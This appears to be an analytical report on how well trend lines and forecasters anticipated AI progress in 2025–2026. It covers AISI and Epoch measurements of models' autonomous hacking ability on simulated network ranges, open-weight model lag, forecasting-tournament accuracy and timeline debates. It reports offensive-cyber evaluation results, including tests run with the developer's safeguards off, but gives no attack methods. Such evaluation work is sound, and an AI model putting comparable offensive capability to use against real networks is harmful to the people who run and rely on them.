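OpenAI's loss figures show a sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to them and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Scaling laws could still predict loss accurately for OpenAI's own researchers, who know what they changed. But anyone outside the company who had extended the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have badly underestimated the later fall, even though loss is the quantity that developers predict best.

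### If algorithms matter more than compute

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that the growth in models' capabilities in recent years had come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get more ability from the same compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

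"Most" allows exceptions, and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic also hasn't published how much compute each model used, so outsiders can't calculate the share of progress that came from algorithms.

Forecasters often combine the two sources of progress into effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

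If compute grows fourfold in a year and better methods triple what each operation achieves, effective compute grows twelvefold. A forecaster who tracks only compute will miss the threefold gain from better methods.

Nobody knows this factor precisely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of about 3 a year, for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, with its own estimate of 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025. The higher figures include training after pretraining and describe how quickly developers can match an ability that already exists, so they don't directly measure progress at the frontier. The difference still matters for forecasting when a dangerous capability will take little compute. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, it will take 10^25 in about two years at a factor of 3, ten months at 16, or seven months at 60.

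The factor may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91% of the efficiency gains, extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 operations, to two changes that help large models much more than small ones. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. Someone who measured progress only on small models would have greatly underestimated it for large ones.

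Compute and release dates therefore fail as predictors for different reasons. Forecasts based on compute go wrong when methods improve, and outsiders may not have the right figure for compute. Forecasts based on release dates account for the usual improvement in methods, which probably explains their lower errors in Pimpale's backtest, but they go wrong when the pace changes, as METR's findings suggest it has.

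Cotra estimates how much research labour would have to increase for overall AI progress to double. Suppose algorithms used to supply half the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and computing power supplied the other half. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, their progress has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour has to increase by roughly the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, this gives a four- to ninefold increase. The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions, but it is a reason to think that a doubling of overall progress could be a sign of much greater automation.

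Forecasters may need a while to find out which account of the acceleration is right. dprkay found that METR's data also fit a one-time jump with the Mythos models followed by a trend of about 25 points a year, 1.63 times as steep as before. After six months, that trend would be about 2 points below a trend of 29 points a year. That gap could easily be noise, because the two pairs of apparent checkpoints on METR's chart differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. Compounding growth should be easier to detect. If the pace doubled again to 58 points a year, the models would be about 15 points above the 29-point trend after six months, although by then they would already have gained as much as the old trend predicted for two years.

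## How well did trend lines anticipate AI hacking ability in 2026?

Hacking offers the best test of forecasting among the dangerous capabilities that companies track. AISI has tested models on it since 2023, and a computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded. AISI had published a trend before the most capable models of 2026 appeared, so the trend can be compared with how those models performed.

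### Measuring ability in hours of human work

AISI's main measure comes from a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

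To turn successes and failures into a time horizon, AISI has used a method developed by METR, which fits an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here, t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 23 minutes. AISI's recent work uses this stricter 80% standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

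AISI keeps the budget low, at 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes new results comparable with old ones and ensures that models fail some of the time. Without this cap, the newest models succeed so often that there is no task length at which their success clearly drops, so AISI can't calculate a horizon.

### Two trends, both too slow

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in early 2023 the best models completed half of the tasks that take an expert a little under ten minutes. By mid-2025 they completed half of those that take an expert more than an hour. The report estimated that this task length was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called this an upper bound on the doubling time and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

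In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months. At the new rate the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the old one. The new estimate covered only the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared, so the choice of period may explain part of the difference.

Two checks supported the faster trend. Its doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's software engineering tests, which use different tasks, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. Then in April 2026 two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends.

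Extrapolating from Sonnet 4.5 at a steady doubling rate shows how large the miss could be. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, and the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times as long, or about 5.5 doublings. If the horizon had doubled every eight months, it would have reached 12 hours after 44 months, in May 2029. If it had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have gotten there after 26 months, in November 2027.

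In May 2026, only about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of the suite's longest tasks (those of eight hours or more) on every attempt, within the 2.5 million token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and it always completed the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

This comparison exaggerates the miss, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model at hacking at the time. If the best model in September 2025 had an 80% horizon of one hour, the faster trend would have reached 12 hours after 17 months, and the error would shrink from 18 months to nine. The error would disappear only if that model's 80% horizon had been nearly four hours. That is hard to believe, since AISI had put even the 50% horizon at only a little over an hour in mid-2025.

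Six tasks are also a very small sample. A model that could reliably solve only 70% of all tasks of this length would have a 12% chance of being able to solve all six. AISI has few human timings for these tasks, so their lengths are uncertain too. Mythos Preview hardly ever failed, so the suite can't show how far the model's horizon extends past 12 hours. AISI could tell that both models had beaten the trend, but not by how much or whether they belonged to a new, faster trend.

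### Epoch's estimate of the jump

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured the jump without relying on task lengths. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

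In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend line had projected for November, seven months later. Someone who had expected a year to prepare for that level of ability would have had five months.

Epoch's figure is probably a better estimate of how far off the trend lines were than the calculation from Sonnet 4.5, because it uses many models and tests. But it isn't fully independent of AISI's work, since the index includes AISI's own tasks and ranges, and some of the values were read off AISI's published charts. Epoch also had to guess the highest possible score on benchmarks with faulty or unsolvable tasks. For one, it assumed that only 65% of the tasks were solvable, though it found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

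The April version of Mythos Preview was stronger than GPT-5.5, but the difference became clear only on newer, harder benchmarks. Epoch gives two reasons why some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better. Some testers had used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had used the April version, but on benchmarks where both models were already close to the maximum score.

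The index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Finding the weakness is a separate skill, and Epoch is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance there. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the increase may come from greater spending rather than greater ability. Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for companies to search their own software with the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

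The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already run other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. No unsaturated benchmark existed for finding flaws in source code, so nobody could draw a trend line for that skill.

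### A range that gave some warning

Models got steadily further through The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, before one completed it. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, averaged 11 steps, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April and was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. By the summer, the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

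The first full successes came when the average attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps. Three of the ten attempts completed all 32, which means the other seven averaged about 18. Anyone who waited for the average to approach 32 before expecting a full success would have been far too late.

The average could still have served as a precursor with a suitable formula. The steps form a chain, so the score is roughly the point at which a model gets stuck. Suppose that it gets past each step with the same probability s and stops at its first failure. Then

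average steps = s + s² + s³ + … + s³²

and the chance of finishing is s³². Solving the first equation for s gives the last column of this table:

| Model | Average steps | Full completions | Chance of finishing, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 11 | none | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | none in 10 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 in 10 | 46% |
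| Leading US models, summer 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest | 80% |

The formula is too optimistic, probably because some steps are much harder than others and several attempts get stuck in the same place. But it would have given a useful warning. An evaluator who applied it to Opus 4.6 in February would have expected the first completion from that model or one soon after it, and Mythos Preview arrived two months later. (Treating the steps as independent, with no stopping, would have given Mythos Preview a chance of about 1 in 160,000.)

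Performance also improved between versions of the same model. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested couldn't complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the first version, though that rise could easily be luck. A forecaster who records one score per model, dated by its release, would miss any improvement of this kind.

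### Zero Energy

After April, AISI began building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier ranges for the model to find. Zero Energy has no planted route and has stronger security controls, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

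AISI tested three OpenAI models on it and published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in all 12.

The November model also needed less time and money. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five hours in the headline was its fastest attempt. Once models reliably pass a test, time and cost can still show improvement that the success rate doesn't.

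AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer". The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI started on its harder ranges after the April results, so Zero Energy is unlikely to have been ready before September. OpenAI released a model that could solve it that same month, so the test may have been out of date almost as soon as it was finished.

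The jump on Zero Energy from no successes to all successes in about two months looks more like an earthquake than the steady climb on The Last Ones does. How sudden it was depends on how far Sol got before it failed. If most of its attempts ended close to the goal, a count of intermediate milestones would have shown that success was near, as it did on The Last Ones, but if they ended near the start, Zero Energy results would have given no warning.

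Tests of separate skills suggest that Sol wasn't far behind GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, gives Sol an average success rate of 94% on individual network-attack tasks and Astra 100%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the rates were 85% and 100%. The two models were almost equal at avoiding detection, at 51% and 52%. Small differences on single tasks can become large ones over a long attack, and a score of 100% doesn't show how low Astra's true failure rate is.

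These figures were little help in predicting the date, though. Irregular tested Sol and found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities Sol found. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that Sol had not reached a new threshold. Someone reading this in July could reasonably have thought that progress was slowing. The clearest warning came in August, when OpenAI tested the unreleased Astra and said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. This was early detection rather than a forecast, because Astra already existed.

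Some of the difference between Sol and Astra may reflect the type of model rather than progress over time, since Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that, according to AISI, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If so, Sol already had the ability in July and the test failed to bring it out.

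A setup error also made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. The models started with more access to internal systems than they should have had, like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. AISI's forecast that the range would last was about the harder version it thought it had built, so it may have been less wrong than it seems. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

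Other features of the test limit what can be inferred from it about real attacks. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. The network had automated security controls, but no team was watching for intruders and responding to them. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The results therefore date the onset of the ability only under test conditions.

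Even in a test, the onset of a capability can be disputed. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold, which includes carrying out new attacks on hardened targets. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. These findings could both be true if Zero Energy is hardened by ordinary standards and Irregular's toughest targets are even harder to attack.

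### How wrong were the trend lines?

Anyone who followed the trends in early 2026 would have been right that hacking ability was growing quickly and that models would soon handle tasks that take experts many hours. They would also have been roughly right about the pace, since a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months implies large changes within a year, and such changes did occur.

The trend lines predicted dates much less accurately. On Epoch's index, the best model in April was seven months ahead of the trend, and the interval allows for an error of more than a year. AISI needed less than seven months to build Zero Energy. An organisation that had relied on the trend to finish a new test or defence just in time would have finished it too late.

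The trends also didn't show how large the next step would be. After Mythos Preview, AISI couldn't tell whether the model was a single break from the trend or the start of a faster one. If it had been an outlier above an unchanged trend line, later models should have made little progress until about November, when the line would have caught up. But The Decoder reported that the leading US models averaged 76% in summer tests on ExploitBench, one of the harder benchmarks in Epoch's index, and in September OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The two results come from different testers, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest a pause.

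The forecasts also all underestimated the pace of progress. The eight-month and 4.7-month trends were both too slow, and AISI expected Zero Energy to last longer than it did. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the institute as surprised by the speed of progress.

A meteorologist whose forecasts were always too cold would add a few degrees. AI forecasters could likewise shift their dates earlier, but they have less basis for choosing how much. The misses in 2026 could all come from a single acceleration, so a correction based on them would be too large if that acceleration ended. For planning safeguards, it is more prudent to treat the date a trend predicts as a late estimate than as the most likely one.

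AISI wrote in May that its fitted curve was not a prediction and that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold. It gave no date or probability for its expectation about Zero Energy, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

### How long until anyone can download it?

The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones has been somewhat more regular. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which makes its safeguards easy to remove. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each open-weight model with earlier closed models that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases.

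The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, was the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested by July 2026. On 70 narrow tasks it performed like Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges it performed like Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

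This range of lags describes the leading open-weight model, and others can be further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it was new. AISI considers results from its cyber ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

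Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, slightly more than Opus 4.6 had in February, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The Decoder described this as consistent with AISI's estimate. But Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, where it scored 32% and never achieved full control of a target. The leading US models achieved full control on 20 of the 41 tasks.

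The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned partly from the outputs of Anthropic's models, which refuse advanced hacking requests. If so, its developers could have copied general programming ability without the most dangerous skills. This is speculation, but it would be one reason for the lag to be longer for hacking than for other abilities. The lag might then change if developers find another source of training data.

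Forecasting when open-weight models will catch up is easier than forecasting the frontier, because a model with the ability already exists. Earthquake early warning also relies on something that has already happened, but it gives seconds of warning rather than months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model should be able to solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. With the longer lag of 2025, the range would be March to July.

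The main doubt is whether the lag will hold after a large jump. AISI says its July results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Astra went further than either. Testing each new open-weight model on the same version of Zero Energy with the same token budget would settle this by the summer of 2027.

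## How well have people predicted AI milestones?

Human forecasters can allow for what a fitted trend line leaves out, such as a new training method or a company's plans. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, was an early test of whether this helps. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025.

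Four of the 38 concerned AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
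| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. They weren't independent, since one general improvement in language models could produce them all. In the extreme case, where the least likely outcome guarantees the other three, the chance is 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The same calculations for the experts give a range from 1 in 500 to 1 in 12. The superforecasters almost certainly underestimated AI progress, but the experts may have been partly unlucky.

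The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as they actually did, and experts expected 60 times as much.

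### Why the median was better but still wrong

Across all 38 questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But even the median was no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

Taking the median of many forecasts removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each forecaster's error on a benchmark score is the sum of a shared error *b* and a personal one with standard deviation *s*. The typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is then

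√(b² + s²/n)

If *b* is 10 percentage points and *s* is 20, a single forecaster is typically off by 22 points, the average of ten by 12, and the average of a hundred by 10.2. The average's typical error stays above 10 points however many forecasters are added. The median behaves similarly.

The 2022 participants were likely to make similar errors because they all saw the same published scores and finished several weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

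### People closer to the field

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress to the end of the year. Most of the 421 respondents had worked on AI or studied it. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

| Question | Latest value given | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
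|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

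These forecasts were much better than those of 2022, although forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks. The largest benchmark error was on hacking. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

Human judgment seems to have added little on the two benchmarks where a comparison is possible. Pimpale and colleagues used a purely statistical method to forecast scores of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, and their errors were nearly the same as the median respondent's.

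Recent data made the forecasts much more accurate. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made after it was about 10% too high.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which is closer to forecasting a dangerous capability threshold. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April. The average Brier score for the other three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three related decisions by one company are a tiny sample, but they provide no evidence that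 people who forecast test scores accurately also forecast thresholds accurately.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Biology experts had already made a much larger error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

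According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialties. The model scored 43.8% overall and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their specialties.

The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team.

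The result came so soon after the survey that the participants must have underestimated what models could already do, or nearly do, and not just the speed of future progress. In a weather forecast, this would be an error in the starting state, and better measurements would reduce it. Someone could have run the best available models on the test and shown the participants the scores before asking for a date.

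Forecasters made the opposite error about a later trial of practical laboratory skills. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned some of them to use language models as well as the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions that 77 superforecasters and experts made beforehand. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

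If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but the true success rate with language models is unlikely to be above about 13%. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with a median of 40% for the group using language models. Superforecasters did best, at 16%, although they had been the worst at predicting AI benchmarks in 2022.

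The forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how well it would do in a laboratory. Adjusting both forecasts to assume faster progress would have made the laboratory forecast worse.

### 2050 or 2027?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters. The panel's short-term forecasts have often predicted slower progress than occurred. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected. That score required solving only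 five of 15 problems, so luck could have helped.

Another forecast was nearly reached even sooner, before the survey had closed. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

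The same survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes, asked about artificial general intelligence. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, revised its own forecasts in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, explain the revision. The groups' milestones differ:

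| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Commercial AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median year 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
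| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that such an AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the conditional forecast gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional, on nobody deliberately slowing development by much.

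The timing of the forecasts explains more of the gap than the definitions do. The panel answered six months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat top experts decades before the panel expects it to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, even though beating top experts is harder. The panel's milestone has extra requirements, such as a limit on cost, but these could hardly add 20 years.

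That report was the main reason for the November revision. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Most of their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the model's simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median arrival date was February 2027.

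The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them use data from one company, Anthropic. If its employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or if its recent gains were a one-time jump, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks many people are only now making revisions they should have made months ago.

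Past accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. The AI Futures Project's record on AI is better than the panel's, but it has erred in the other direction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated in August that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. But by November, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

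### A bias that forecasters could correct?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

Todd's own forecasts underestimated the pace of progress for two reasons. Progress sped up in 2024, but Todd assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, although it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting both mistakes.

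However, the record exaggerates how much forecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) explains that a question such as "Will this happen by 2040?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Suppose 100 milestones each have a 50% chance of happening by 2040 and a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. A calibrated forecaster gives each a 50% chance of happening by 2040. At the end of 2026, about ten have happened and none has failed, so the forecaster seems to have given 50% to events that always happen. In data from the forecasting site Metaculus, 35 such questions out of 2,018 were enough to shift the calibration curve visibly.

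*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of hard mathematics problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. That is well before 2040, but the forecast could be scored early only if AI succeeded. The virology result has the same weakness. The hacking and revenue forecasts for 2025 avoid it because they were for a fixed date, and both were too low.

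The evidence suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate progress on tests of ability, and that they could correct much of this bias by measuring current models and giving weight to the latest trend. It doesn't justify moving all forecast dates earlier, because the forecasts for 2025 needed almost no correction on two benchmarks but a large one on hacking, and the laboratory forecasts were too high. The acceleration of 2026 also differs from the earlier misses because it surprised even people who had followed the data closely and expected rapid progress.

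A better record would consist of many forecasts for fixed dates, scored only when those dates arrive. Each forecast would be a probability distribution, so that scorers could record the percentile at which the result fell. If forecasters are biased toward slow progress, most results will be faster than the median forecast year after year, and a correction based on one year's errors will improve the next year's forecasts. If the pace is unpredictable, the errors will change direction and the correction will fail about as often as it helps, so forecasters would have to widen their ranges instead of shifting them.

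This will take years, because forecasts about the same year tend to err together. Even if each year's forecasts were equally likely to err in either direction, five years in a row would all err the same way one time in 16. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that a study of forecasting platforms had about a million resolved questions across 12 subject areas.

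## What precautions suit a danger that can only be partly forecast?

AI developers and governments have to choose precautions now, while forecasts of dangerous capabilities are still unreliable. Preparations for hurricanes and earthquakes are two models. When a hurricane approaches, people board up windows and leave the coast for a few days. They couldn't live like that all year, so they need a forecast good enough to pick out the dangerous days. Engineers in earthquake zones expect no useful warning, so building codes there require new buildings to withstand strong shaking at any time, although the extra strength is needed in very few years of a building's life.

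### When a warning is worth acting on

The rule for evacuating a city before an earthquake applies to both models. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the danger exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

Suppose the precaution costs 1 for each month it is in force, and the event happens in 4% of months. Four policies then have these average costs:

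| Policy | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Never act | 2.00 |
| Always act | 1.00 |
| Act on warnings in 8% of months, which catch 80% of events | 0.48 |
| Act on warnings in 8% of months, which catch 40% of events | 1.28 |

Acting on good warnings costs half as much as permanent protection, even though most of the warnings are false alarms. The warnings in the last row also show some skill, since they are right five times as often as random warnings, but relying on them costs more than permanent protection.

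Uncertainty about the probability also favours acting, because failing to take a needed precaution is a much larger mistake than taking a needless one. A needless precaution wastes at most 1, while omitting a needed one can lose a net 49. If a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is 5%, and acting is the better choice despite a 50% chance that the true figure is below the 2% needed to justify it.

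### When to have safeguards ready

Unlike a storm, an AI capability stays once it has arrived. A forecast of its onset can therefore help a developer decide when to start protecting a model, but not when to stop. If going a month without safeguards after onset is 50 times as bad as running them for a month, they should be working by the date when there is a 2% chance that onset has already happened.

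Safeguards may need to be ready well before the most likely date of onset. Suppose a developer expects onset in 12 months, needs six months to build safeguards, and wants them ready before the chance of onset reaches 2%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months, the chance reaches 2% after 7.9 months, so the developer can wait almost two months before starting. If the standard deviation is four months, the chance reaches 2% after 3.8 months, so the developer needed to start more than two months ago.

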